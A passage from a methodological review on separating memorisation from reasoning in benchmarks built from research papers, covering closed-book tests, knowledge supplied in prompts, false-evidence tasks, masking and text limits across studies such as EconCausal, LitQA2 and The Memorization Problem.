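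Models can also get answers right by guessing. In the QASPER task, described in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), the model must first decide whether the paper answers the question. In a sample of 50 questions that matches the mix of question types in QASPER's development set, 12 have no answer in the paper and 13 are yes/no questions. A model that always replied "unanswerable" would be right about 24 percent of the time without reading or remembering anything.

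LitQA2 suits a closed-book test better. Its questions ask for specific facts from biology papers and are designed to require more than the abstract. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) presents a literature search tool from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and evaluates it on LitQA2, with the multiple-choice questions made open-ended so that models cannot guess from a list of options. GPT-5.4 scored 17.6 percent without retrieval, 70.3 percent with web search and 78.9 percent with the new tool.

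| Test and model | Without evidence | With evidence | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconCausal, 19 models, context added | 68.0% | 73.6% | 18% |
| BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5, search tools | 44.5% | 73.0% | 51% |
| BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, search tools | 20.4% | 69.8% | 62% |
| LitQA2, GPT-5.4, web search | 17.6% | 70.3% | 64% |
| LitQA2, GPT-5.4, EMBL AI Librarian | 17.6% | 78.9% | 74% |

The value for EconCausal is low largely because its contexts contain no results, whereas a LitQA2 paper contains the answer. G also depends on how hard the evidence is to find. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) ran LitQA2 with a retrieval tool that already held every source paper, which is easier than searching the open web. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces a successor, LitQA3, in which models again receive no context and must find the paper themselves, so a wrong answer can mean that the model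 misread the paper or that it never found it.

*CGBench* (2025) asks models to judge what a paper's evidence shows about a genetic variant. To check for memorisation, the researchers replaced the paper with its PubMed ID, the number that identifies it in a medical index. The models' results without the text were not random, but the researchers concluded that the models did rely on the papers' content. They also found that the broader classification tasks contained other cues. For example, a model may answer from existing knowledge that a variant causes disease. The finest level of classification required the paper.

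*ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which asks models to find earlier papers that could inspire a piece of research, describes a more generous memory test. In the closed-book condition, the model gets the query and the source paper's title and abstract, then names up to 30 earlier papers without using tools. The researchers match each named title to a search engine's top hit, however poor the match. An invented title can therefore be matched to a real, relevant paper, which would overstate what the model remembers.

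Closed-book tests can also filter out questions that models can answer without the evidence. *RECON* (2026), which tests how agents use long case files rather than papers, first ran three models on all 1,604 questions without the files and dropped the 190 that at least two models answered correctly. This removes questions that those models could answer from memory or by guessing, but it keeps any that only one model answered correctly and any whose answers a later model has learned.

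Inventing the content is more thorough. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes CL-Bench, for which experts made up material such as the laws of fictional countries, altered real facts, or chose very obscure ones. GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks without the context. A benchmark built from real papers can't invent its content and still be about real findings.

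### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Researchers can also give every model the same knowledge, rather than taking evidence away, and see what differences remain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for science questions in general in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They first assembled SciReas, a set of 15,567 questions that require both knowledge and several steps of reasoning, drawn from ten existing benchmarks.

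SciReas-Pro is a harder subset of 1,260 of these questions, which OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong when set to reason briefly but right when set to reason at length. Each model has the same stored knowledge in both settings, so the extra correct answers should come from reasoning.

Their second tool, KRUX, separates the two more directly. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, works through a question. A language model extracts the general facts from its reasoning, leaving out anything specific to the question or its options. The researchers then add these facts before the same question and give both to a weaker model. As a control, they give the weaker model facts extracted from its own reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

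| Model | With its own facts | With DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after reasoning training | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after reasoning training | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Providing DeepSeek-R1's facts in the prompt improved scores more than training did. Untrained Qwen with the facts beat trained Qwen without them, and the same was true of Llama. When both versions of a model had the same facts, the trained one still led by 7 points for Qwen and 11 for Llama. That lead is the best estimate here of what reasoning adds once the knowledge is in the prompt.

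Li and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is not clean, because a list of the right facts also shows which facts matter and so works partly as a hint. Another of their experiments suggests that this effect is real. They trained Qwen on mathematics alone, extracted facts from its reasoning on science questions, and quizzed the trained and untrained versions on those facts. The two versions answered about the same share correctly, 73.0 and 72.3 percent on the GPQA facts. Yet on another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the untrained model's score rose from 59.0 to 63.7 percent when it received the trained model's facts instead of its own. It could already recall most of those facts when quizzed, but had not retrieved them in its own reasoning.

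This also makes SciReas-Pro results harder to interpret, because a model that reasons longer may succeed by recalling more. The same is true of EconCausal, where a context can help by giving the model new information or by prompting it to recall a study from training.

### Changing the evidence

Tasks 2 and 3 of EconCausal test whether answers follow the evidence. In Task 2, the model receives a finding from one study, the source, and predicts the result of another, the target. In one example, the source finding is that a higher subsidy increased insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China. The target question is about the same relationship on CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange. The sign of the effect may be the same in both studies or differ.

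Lee and colleagues compared three versions of each question: the target alone, the target with an unrelated finding from another study, and the target with the related finding.

| | Target alone | With unrelated finding | With related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs agree (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| Signs differ (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

The unrelated finding, which serves as a placebo, lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both groups, so any extra text is slightly distracting. Compared with the placebo, a related finding raised accuracy by 8 points when the signs agreed and lowered it by almost 8 when they differed. The models therefore responded to what the finding was about, not just to the presence of a sign.

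When the signs differed, the models copied the source's sign in 44.1 percent of cases, about as often as they gave the right answer. When given the target alone, they gave that wrong sign in 28 percent of cases. Accuracy fell most, by 17.3 points, in the 50 pairs where one study found an increase and the other a decrease.

Relying on a related study is reasonable, since its sign is usually right. But the models mostly did not use the two contexts to work out when the finding carries over, as a careful reader would. Their gains on the agreeing pairs and losses on the others almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 74.8 percent with the related finding and 75.1 percent without it.

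Task 3 presents each of the 415 pairs three times, replacing the source's sign with a different wrong label each time, so that all three wrong labels are used. The models receive no warning. Nothing else changes, so any difference between a model's three answers comes from the false label or from randomness in its output. The answers differed in 48.8 percent of cases overall (41.8 percent for closed models and 60.9 percent for open ones).

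To rule out randomness and fixed preferences for one label, Lee and colleagues counted how often an answer matched the displayed false label. The rate was 32.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent when they kept the answers and shuffled the displayed labels among the three versions. The 15-point gap is good evidence that the false report itself influenced the answers.

### When following the evidence is a mistake

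A model that follows the false label shows some grounding, since its answer depends on the evidence. Yet Task 3 rewards a model that does not follow the label, even though that model may show no grounding, because the correct answer is still what the target study found. Such a model may judge from the target's context that the reported sign is implausible or does not apply to the target study. Or it may remember the target study's result, in which case reports about other studies would not change its answer.

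The economists who took the test answered only 23.3 percent of their Task 3 questions correctly, while the closed models averaged 50.3 percent on the same questions. On Task 2, where the source findings were true, the two groups scored about the same, at 70.0 and 68.9 percent. Readers who trust a false report and reason sensibly from it will often reach a wrong answer. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a high Task 3 score is not necessarily a sign of good reasoning.

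Longer reasoning did not help the models either. Lee and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 models from low to high and switched on extended thinking in Claude Haiku, on subsets of 100 items. Task 3 accuracy fell by 9.7 points on average, and agreement with the false labels rose by the same amount. The models may have been reasoning more carefully from a false premise.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results illustrate how a model can be robust without grounding its answers in the evidence. Its score was only 3 points lower on Task 3 than on Task 2, while the average closed model's score was 14 points lower. On the pairs where a true source finding pointed to the wrong answer, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with an average of 50.7 percent for the closed models. It also named far more source papers than any other model. Either strong judgement or memory of the target studies would explain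 its robustness.

Across the 12 closed models, the correlation between the share of papers a model could name and its Task 3 accuracy is 0.76, calculated from the published scores. More capable models probably do better at both, so the correlation would exist even if memory played no part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named 22 percent of the papers, yet lost only about 1 point to the false signs. A model evidently doesn't need to recall many titles to be robust, though Sonnet may remember findings from papers it can't name.

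A better comparison would use a single model. If Gemini 3.1 Pro resists false signs equally well for target papers it can and cannot name, memory is a weaker explanation for that resistance. Lee and colleagues ran their recall probe on Task 1 items, so their results don't allow this check. Researchers could also change the instruction to ask what the supplied report implies. A model that sticks to the published result would then be wrong, so memory would be a handicap.

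### Errors planted in papers

Some benchmarks alter a paper and ask the model to find the alteration. Remembering the original paper can directly help the model, as it can on BrainBench.

*Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScholScan, a benchmark of 1,800 questions from 715 papers. The model receives one or more full papers and a broad instruction, such as to check the methods section for measurement problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted some of the errors by editing sentences in several parts of accepted papers from *Nature Communications* and the machine-learning conference ICLR. Other errors are real and come from rejected ICLR submissions, whose public reviews had pointed them out. Ten experts checked the questions and discarded 1,700 of the 3,500 candidates.

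One error in the benchmark is a drug dose that appears as 1.5 mg/kg in one figure and 15 mg/kg in another. A careful reader finds this by comparing the figures. If the error was planted, a model that remembers the original dose can notice the wrong one without comparing them. A real error has no correct original for a model to remember, although the model may have read the public review that describes the mistake. The main results give scores by type of error but not by origin, so they do not show whether models did better on planted errors.

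The low scores limit how much memory could have helped. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with text input, scored 30.3 out of 100. Besides spotting the change, a model must locate the evidence and give the steps of the argument, and it loses points for listing unrelated errors. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the planted errors itself, so it may have had an advantage in recognising them that is unrelated to the original papers.

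As a control for memorisation, researchers could change a dose everywhere it appears in a paper, along with every result that depends on it. The altered paper would be consistent, so a model reasoning from the text would find nothing wrong. A model that objected to the new dose would probably be remembering the old one, unless the new dose was implausible in itself.

*SciReview* reduces the problem by using passages written by experts, who left out errors that a model could catch by looking up a fact. To find the remaining errors, the model must work through the argument in the passage. GPT-5.4 found 62 percent of the errors when false alarms carried no penalty, but its score fell to 10 percent when they did. A model that objects to nearly everything will find most planted errors without understanding or remembering the text, so a test of this kind must penalise false alarms for its scores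 to provide any evidence of reasoning.

### Models that know few facts

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models to have less factual knowledge, whereas the experiments above try to work around that knowledge. Before training, they replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder for a name throughout a document. They also trained a second model of the same design on the original text, so any difference between the two should come from the masking.

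On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, scored 27.5 percent without the passages, and its masked counterpart scored 1.9 percent. With the passages, the ordinary model scored 49.8 percent and the masked one 56.7 percent. G is therefore 31 percent for the ordinary model and 56 percent for the masked one. The masked model lost most of its closed-book ability but still scored higher when given the passages. It also did better when a search failed to return the right passage, and it more often declined to answer.

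Masking the test questions causes part of the collapse in closed-book scores. Cohen and colleagues mask them in the same way as the training text, so a question about a named person becomes one about a placeholder, which no model could answer from memory. The scores with passages are more informative because they show that a model can learn to read without learning who did what. But the largest models had only 3 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned every model on each benchmark, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that score highest on the paper-based tests.

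Masking names would also leave much of a scientific paper intact. In an account of Card and Krueger's study, it would replace "New Jersey" and "Pennsylvania" but keep the two wage levels, because Cohen and colleagues chose not to mask numbers. It would also keep the statement that employment rose. A model trained on that text could still learn the finding.

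## Separating the question from its source paper

Cohen and colleagues masked the training text, but benchmark builders cannot do this for a model that another company has already trained. They can change only the questions. Decoupling means changing an item so that it no longer prompts the model to recall the document it came from. Builders can do this by removing bibliographic details, rewriting passages, masking names and dates, or combining material from two papers.

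### What each step blocks

Removing the title, authors and journal is the easiest step. It blocks recall that depends on the paper's name and loses little useful information, since a journal's name is hardly evidence about an effect. However, a model can still recall the paper from the question's content. EconCausal items already omit these details, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro fully identified 77.9 percent of the source papers in the recall probe.

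Rewriting a passage as a short neutral description blocks recall that depends on exact wording, such as completing a memorised sentence. A model may still recall the substance, because the paraphrase describes the same study. What the description includes therefore matters more than how it is phrased. The time, place, population and background in an EconCausal context are also the details a reader would use to identify the study. Lee and colleagues' quality filter checked whether contexts revealed the sign, but not whether they identified the paper.

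Masking replaces names, dates, places and sometimes numbers with placeholders such as FIRM_1. This blocks recall prompted by those details but leaves in place whatever the rest of the text implies. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes a variant that replaces each detail with a similar one from another text, which preserves more information than summarising does. In a research item, however, a swapped detail can mislead the model. If a benchmark builder moved a New Jersey study to Texas, a model that reasoned carefully would consider the Texas labour market, although the results came from New Jersey.

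Task 2 of EconCausal pairs a finding from one paper with a setting from another. Recalling the first paper barely helps a model, because its finding is already in the prompt, but recalling the second still gives the answer away. Lee and colleagues also paired only papers where one cites the other, so a model that remembers the citing paper may remember its comparison of the two results. If a benchmark builder invented the second setting, there would be no paper to recall, but also no published result to use as the correct answer.

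### Masking the minimum-wage item

The minimum-wage item shows how these steps affect a single question. Each row below removes more than the one above it.

| Version | What the model reads | What could still identify the study | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | A rise from $4.25 to $5.05, eastern Pennsylvania, two periods in 1992, a regional recession | Almost every detail | Nothing |
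| Mask places and dates | A rise from $4.25 to $5.05, a neighbouring region for comparison, a recession | The two wage levels | Knowledge of the local economy and the period |
| Mask wage levels | A rise of about 19 percent, a neighbouring region, a recession | The combination of design and recession | Whether the old minimum was high or low for the area |
| Drop the setting | A government raises the minimum wage | The topic, because the study is so famous | The size of the rise and the state of the economy |
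| Generalise the treatment | A government raises the minimum price of something firms buy | Very little | The fact that firms are buying labour |

Lee and colleagues did not test masked versions, so the last two columns are judgements based on the text. The second version probably does very little to hide the source paper, because few other studies can share that pair of wage levels. Replacing the wages with a percentage removes the most distinctive clue and keeps the size of the change, but it omits the wage levels, and how strongly a minimum wage affects employers depends on what they already pay.

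By the fourth version, the published answer no longer follows from the question. An economist who knows only that a government raised the minimum wage has good reason to answer "−" or "None". The fifth version also removes the argument from employers' wage-setting power, so "−" is clearly the sensible answer. If a model switched from "+" to "−" here, its score would fall, whether the new wording no longer triggered a memorised answer or the model had responded correctly to a different question.

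Builders cannot simply delete identifying details and keep useful ones, because some details are both. The recession bears directly on employment, but it also narrows down the time and place. Builders can probably keep descriptions short without losing much, although choosing which facts to include is harder. When Lee and colleagues raised the limit on both contexts in Task 2 from 100 to 300 words, average accuracy rose by only 0.66 points, with changes for individual models ranging from −7.7 to +10.8 points.

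### The Memorization Problem

The most detailed study of masking comes from finance, where researchers ask language models to forecast past events to judge how well they would predict new ones. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) argues that such tests cannot measure forecasting skill when the events fall within the model's training period.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model would have judged the housing market in 2007. Ideally, they would train the same model only on text available at the time and record its answer, Y\*. In practice, they have a model trained on later text as well, and see its answer, Y. If Y is correct, the model may have reasoned well or recalled the crash. If Y is wrong, the model may have made a genuine mistake or imitated what forecasters believed in 2007. Any value of Y is compatible with any value of Y\*, so the researcher cannot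 infer anything about Y\* from Y. Economists call such a quantity non-identified. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that Y\* is non-identified for models instructed to ignore later information and for models trained to "forget" it.

The proof is sound but depends on assuming nothing about how models behave. If a model that cannot name a paper usually doesn't know the paper's result either, then its score on papers it cannot name is informative. The argument is useful because it shows that researchers need to state and defend such assumptions, which the scores alone cannot justify.

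Masking could address memorisation, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for it. First, the full model and a model trained only on earlier text must give the same answer to the masked question. Second, the full model must do better than a simple baseline on that question. If it doesn't, the model may lack skill or masking may have removed too much.

Researchers cannot check the first condition directly, so they ask the model to reconstruct what they masked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat a successful reconstruction as proof that masking failed. They rightly treat an unsuccessful attempt as inconclusive, since another prompt might succeed. Treating success as proof goes slightly too far, because a model could recognise a company and still give the answer it would have given without later knowledge.

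In one test of recall, GPT-4o had to give the value of a named data series on a given date. In another, it had to identify the date of a *Wall Street Journal* issue from the front-page headlines. The model's training data end in October 2023.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before October 2023 | From October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
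| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Year of the headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |
| Exact date of the headlines | 47.0% correct | 7.9% correct |

The drop after the cutoff is strong evidence of memory, even though the later GDP figure covers only six quarters. Recall was also better for well-known companies. Before the cutoff, the average error for share prices was 11.3 percent among the largest fifth of companies and 24.7 percent among the smallest.

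Lopez-Lira and colleagues also suggest that hints can help a model recall more of what it memorised. When they supplied Apple's share prices for the previous two months, the average error fell from 36.4 to 5.9 percent. This evidence is weak, because a model can get close by repeating the last price supplied. After the cutoff, when GPT-4o had no memorised prices to recall, the average error with the same hints was 4.1 percent.

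### Rebuilding masked names

Lopez-Lira and colleagues then masked the names, numbers, places and dates in chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls between 2006 and 2023, and asked GPT-4o to identify the company, year and quarter. It named 65.8 percent of large companies, 40.8 percent of medium ones and 30.9 percent of small ones, and it identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. It was worse at dates, giving the exact quarter and year for only 6 to 8 percent of calls in the three size groups, although it did so for 93.2 percent of Apple's calls.

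One statement came from Ethan Allen, a furniture company. The masked version still mentioned wholesale and retail divisions, design centres, a large order for new products and a recent change in tax law. None of these details names the company, but few companies fit all of them. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

GPT-4o identified companies less often from shorter texts. From a single masked headline, it named the company 7.5 percent of the time among the largest tenth of companies, where random guessing would score 1.4 percent. From a month's headlines about one company, at least ten at a time, it succeeded in 21.1 percent of cases before the cutoff and 28.6 percent of 133 cases after it. Since the model could not have read the later headlines, it must have inferred those companies from what it already knew about their businesses.

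All of these tests use economic and financial data, not research papers. The logical argument applies equally to papers, because a published result can take the place of a past event. The recall measurements apply less well, because unemployment figures and share indexes appear in a vast number of documents, while many papers appear in only a few. The weaker recall for small companies suggests that models also remember obscure papers less well than famous ones.

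The masking results could understate the problem for papers, because an EconCausal context is longer than a headline and a study often combines a policy, place and population in a way that no other study does. GPT-4o is also an old model, and in Lee and colleagues' recall probe it fully identified only 5.9 percent of the source papers, far fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reconstruction also matters more for papers, because a model that recognises a paper often knows its main finding, whereas knowing that a statement came from Apple does not reveal what happened to its shares that quarter.

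### What masking costs

If a score falls after masking, the model may have lost access to memories or to useful evidence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, separated the two by using earnings calls from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models could not remember the outcomes. In their example, a layoff of 10,000 employees suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Masking turns both announcements into the same sentence about FIRM_1 and NUMBER_1.

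GPT-4o mini read each call and estimated the chance that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. Wu and colleagues masked the calls in two ways, with software that detects names and numbers and with a language model that also paraphrased the text. Their mathematical model links the score from the masked text, A, to the score from the original, R:

A = ρR + u

The original and masked scores both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ρ is the correlation between them, and u is distortion unrelated to R. If the masked score contains no useful information beyond the original, it explains ρ² times as much of the variation in outcomes as the original does. A correlation of 0.8 would therefore reduce explanatory power by 36 percent.

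The results fit this account. Scores from the masked text predicted downgrades less well, and when Wu and colleagues put both scores in one regression, only the original score remained statistically significant. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and people, recovered more of the lost accuracy than keeping place names did. About 59 percent of the loss arose because the model judged the same passage differently after masking, and the rest because it lost a passage or relied on a different one. This suggests that the wage levels in the minimum-wage item may be more than mere labels.

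Names can also make a model perform worse. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, removed company names from news headlines and found that a trading strategy based on GPT-3.5's judgements did better, even within the training period. They concluded that general knowledge about a company had distracted the model from the news. An unchanged score after masking therefore does not rule out memorisation, because losing a helpful memory can lower the score by as much as removing a distraction raises it.

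A comparison across the cutoff can help to separate these effects. Researchers could mask papers from before and after the cutoff in the same way and calculate:

M = (drop in accuracy on older papers) − (drop in accuracy on newer papers)

If masking lowers scores by 12 points on older papers and 5 on newer ones, M is 7 points. The 5-point drop reflects the net effect of losing both useful and distracting details, and the other 7 points are the estimated effect of the memories that masking blocked. This estimate requires the two sets to be similar in difficulty and in how much they depend on the masked details. It also misses any memory that survives masking. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) argues that masking fails, and tries to diagnose memory's influence on forecasts instead of trying to remove the memory.

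The same trade-off appears in ordinary multiple-choice tests. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) scored methods of revising contaminated benchmarks on fidelity (how well the revised test preserves the original evaluation) and resistance to contamination. Small edits tended to have high fidelity but low resistance, while larger changes tended to have the reverse.

### ArtifactLinker's four levels

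Yu, You and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLinker*, tested masking on a task closer to research. Their system uses a network of AI models, datasets, papers and code from Hugging Face to predict which models have results on which datasets, and what they scored. A language model first summarised the descriptions and removed all scores. Yu and colleagues then masked the summaries at four levels:

- Level 0 removes only the scores.
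- Level 1 also masks dataset names.
- Level 2 also masks the type of task.
- Level 3 also masks details that identify an entry, and phrases that suggest a place on a leaderboard.

For the text-based language models, average precision fell from 0.820 at level 1 to 0.738 at level 3. This metric measures how well a system ranks true pairs of models and datasets above false ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which scores yes-or-no predictions from −1 to 1 with guessing near 0, fell from 0.615 to 0.419. Systems that relied mainly on the network of known links were almost unaffected; one had an average precision of 0.149 at level 0 and 0.146 at level 3.

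Yu and colleagues conclude that the descriptions contained shortcuts. This is plausible for the leaderboard phrases, which can hint at the answer. But the type of task is legitimate evidence for deciding whether a translation model has a result on a translation dataset. Both kinds of information are removed between level 1 and level 3, so comparing those levels cannot show how much of the fall came from each. The comparison also does not measure the effect of masking dataset names, because they are already masked at level 1. The precision of 0.738 after the strictest masking could reflect sound inference from the remaining text as well as surviving clues.

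### Moving titles and abstracts between records

Another approach keeps the text of a paper but changes or hides its metadata. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write short reviews or position papers. Each prompt showed 30 papers chosen at random from 120 real papers on a machine-learning technique, and allowed at most ten citations. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the author names, reassigned the years and hid the journals and citation counts.

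The models strongly favoured the same papers. The most-cited tenth of papers received 23 to 30 percent of each model's citations, compared with 15.6 percent if the model had chosen at random. Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable shared preference. The models might have remembered which papers researchers cite most. Alemohammad and colleagues point out that hiding the other details cannot rule this out, because the abstract has to stay and is the text a model would recognise.

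The first experiment tested whether the wording mattered. Each model rewrote all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini repeated the task with every version. Four sets of rewrites kept the meaning but shared at most 5 percent of their five-word sequences with the originals. With these, GPT-5 mini's preferences correlated at 0.96 to 1.00 with its original ones, after correction for random variation. The correlation fell to about 0.92 only for two sets of rewrites that had changed the meaning.

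Next, they moved every title and abstract to a different record, leaving each record's invented author, year and places in the lists unchanged. They repeated this with six different shuffles. They then compared each record's new citation rate with its own earlier rate and the earlier rate of the text it had received. The text's earlier rate had a weight of 0.97 and the record's had 0.03, so the preference moved almost entirely with the title and abstract.

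The experiment shows that the invented details had little influence, but it does not separate the effect of the abstract from that of memory. A model that has learned that a paper is widely cited could recognise its abstract in any record or wording. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned a citation consensus in training or have similar criteria for what makes a paper citable. Some preference can arise without memory, since the models' citations were also concentrated among new papers that the models had written.

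The paraphrase result is more useful for benchmark builders because it shows that rewriting an item can remove every distinctive phrase without changing the model's behaviour. The invented details accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mostly because of the surnames, so swapping in false names can introduce a small bias.

### Identifying authors of unseen papers

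A model can also recognise an author's work without having read the paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, studied peer review in which reviewers do not see the authors' names. They used more than 12,000 papers published in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. For each paper, the models received only the title and abstract and ranked five possible authors, one of whom was the real author.

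Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first among five candidates in 42 percent of cases when the other four worked on similar topics. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, did so in 11 percent. Random guessing would score 20 percent, so the human figure is oddly low, and it is better to compare the model with chance than with people.

The choice of alternatives made a large difference. Gloire and Mitra also looked at the shortest list of candidates to which the model gave a combined probability of at least 50 percent.

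| Source of the other four candidates | Average length of list | List includes the true author | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random authors | 1.82 | 84.1% | 36% |
| Similar researchers, from Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 61.6% | 39% |
| Similar researchers, from OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51.5% | 56% |

The last column is the average length of the list divided by five. With the closest alternatives, from OpenAlex, the model did no better than chance on this measure. Gloire and Mitra conclude that authorship signals survive even in this case, but they compare the model with the human rate of 22 percent. The safer conclusion is that models can often match a new paper to a researcher's usual topics, but much less easily when several candidates share those topics.

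Inferring who wrote a paper published after the training cutoff still depends on training, because the model has to know what the candidates worked on before. But it is not document recall, since the model cannot have learned the new paper's findings. A correct author's name in a recall probe is therefore weaker evidence of memory than an exact title. Running the probe on papers from after the cutoff would show how often a model can identify authors by inference alone. Only a higher rate on older papers would suggest recall of the papers themselves.

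A model may guess from a study's topic and method which economist wrote it, then predict the kind of result that economist usually reports. This can happen even if the item omits the author's name and the model has never seen the paper.

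## Limiting the text the model may read

Besides masking details in an item, benchmark builders can limit how much the model reads. They may delete a paper's results and conclusions, supply only its title and abstract or a few chosen passages, set a word limit, or turn off web search.

Limiting the text a model may read can keep the answer out of the prompt, so that the model cannot copy it, and can remove wording that might lead the model to recall the paper. A limit can achieve one of these aims without the other. Deleting the results keeps the answer out, but the remaining description of the methods may still identify the paper. Supplying only the abstract removes most of the paper's distinctive wording, but abstracts usually state the main finding, which makes them unsuitable for a test that asks the model to predict that finding. Turning off search prevents the model from looking up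 the answer but does not affect what it remembers.

### Why a shorter item can reward memory

Less text also leaves less to reason from. Let *r* be the accuracy a model would reach without remembering the paper, and *m* the share of items on which the text prompts it to recall the answer. If recall always gives the right answer, and is equally likely on easy and hard items, then:

A = r + m(1 − r)

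Memory helps only on items the model would otherwise get wrong, so it adds *m*(1 − *r*) to the score, where *m* is the share of papers the model recalls and *r* is the share of items it would answer correctly without memory. If a full methods section gives *r* = 85 percent and *m* = 80 percent, memory adds 12 points. A 100-word summary might lower both to 60 percent, and memory would then add 24 points even though the model recalls fewer papers.

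A title alone is the extreme case because it identifies the paper but provides almost no evidence, which is why titles worked well as a recall probe in *Priced Guidance*. Shortening an item reduces the contribution of memory only if it lowers m(1 − r), so if the error rate without recall (1 − r) doubles, the share of items recalled (m) has to fall by more than half. The meaning of *r* also changes in a short item, because a model with little evidence has to rely mostly on general knowledge of the field.

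### Comparing research ideas without their results

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, removed results from descriptions of AI methods on a large scale. They collected leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by their scores on a benchmark, from the website Papers with Code. A language model described each method from its paper, leaving out results, comparisons, the year, and the names of authors and models. The researchers checked the descriptions used for testing by hand and corrected or removed any that still revealed results.

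For each question, models read the goal of a leaderboard and descriptions of two methods, then chose which method scored higher. The 11,488 pairs are split into 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. Models saw each pair in both orders, and an answer counted as correct only if they chose the better method both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 percent, and always choosing the first method would score zero.

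| Model | Language-processing test, 869 pairs | Other fields, papers from 2024 on, 705 pairs | Papers from 2025 on, 52 of those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 48.4% | 57.7% |

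Mule and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain the gains, because the descriptions do not contain the outcome and a model would have to store a huge number of pairwise comparisons across 1,918 leaderboards. They add that untrained models did badly, even though those models may have read the same papers.

Memorisation is easier than the number of comparisons suggests. A leaderboard with 100 methods has 4,950 pairs but only 100 scores, and a model that has memorised two scores can work out which is higher. The researchers rescaled the scores, but this does not change the ranking on the roughly 85 percent of leaderboards that use a single measure. The model may not even need to combine scores from two papers, because a paper that introduces a method often lists competing methods' scores in the same table. Mule and colleagues used pairs reported together like this when they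 looked for published explanations of why one method had beaten another.

A model that recalls scores only roughly could still rank most pairs correctly. Suppose it recalls each score with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation equals that of the scores on the leaderboard. If two true scores are Δ standard deviations apart, the model ranks them correctly with probability Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 76 percent for a gap of one standard deviation, 92 percent for two and 98 percent for three. With the mix of gaps in the test set, the model would rank about 84 percent of the pairs correctly, more than any trained model did.

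To use such memories, the model would have to recognise both methods from anonymous descriptions. Removing the names is therefore a better safeguard than the number of pairs, but the descriptions include algorithms and mathematical details that could identify a well-known method. A recall probe on the descriptions would show how often the model recognises a method.

The poor scores of the untrained models are also weak evidence against memorisation. Without reasoning, Qwen3 scored 20.1 percent, below chance, which suggests it often chose one position regardless of what it had learned. Training might then have taught it to use information it had already learned, including memorised scores. Mule and colleagues also report that Qwen3 correctly predicted that one audio method would win on one benchmark and lose on another. They attribute this to reasoning about the benchmarks, but a model that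 had memorised both results would give the same answers.

A model can also use the methods' dates as a shortcut. In the test set, the newer method won in 55 percent of pairs, and in another 23 percent both came from the same year. Choosing the newer method, and guessing when the years matched, would score about 61 percent, the same as GPT-5. The descriptions omit the year, but a model can often infer it from the techniques. However, the directly trained Qwen3 scored 69.7 percent on pairs where the older method won, so it was not simply following dates.

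The strongest evidence against memory comes from the 2025 papers, on which both trained models scored well above 25 percent. With only 52 pairs, these scores have a margin of error of about 13 points, so they show some ability to predict results but not how much. GPT-5 may have scored lower outside language processing because it remembered fewer of those results, or because the comparisons were harder, since that set includes pairs with very small differences.

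### Titles and abstracts compared with full papers

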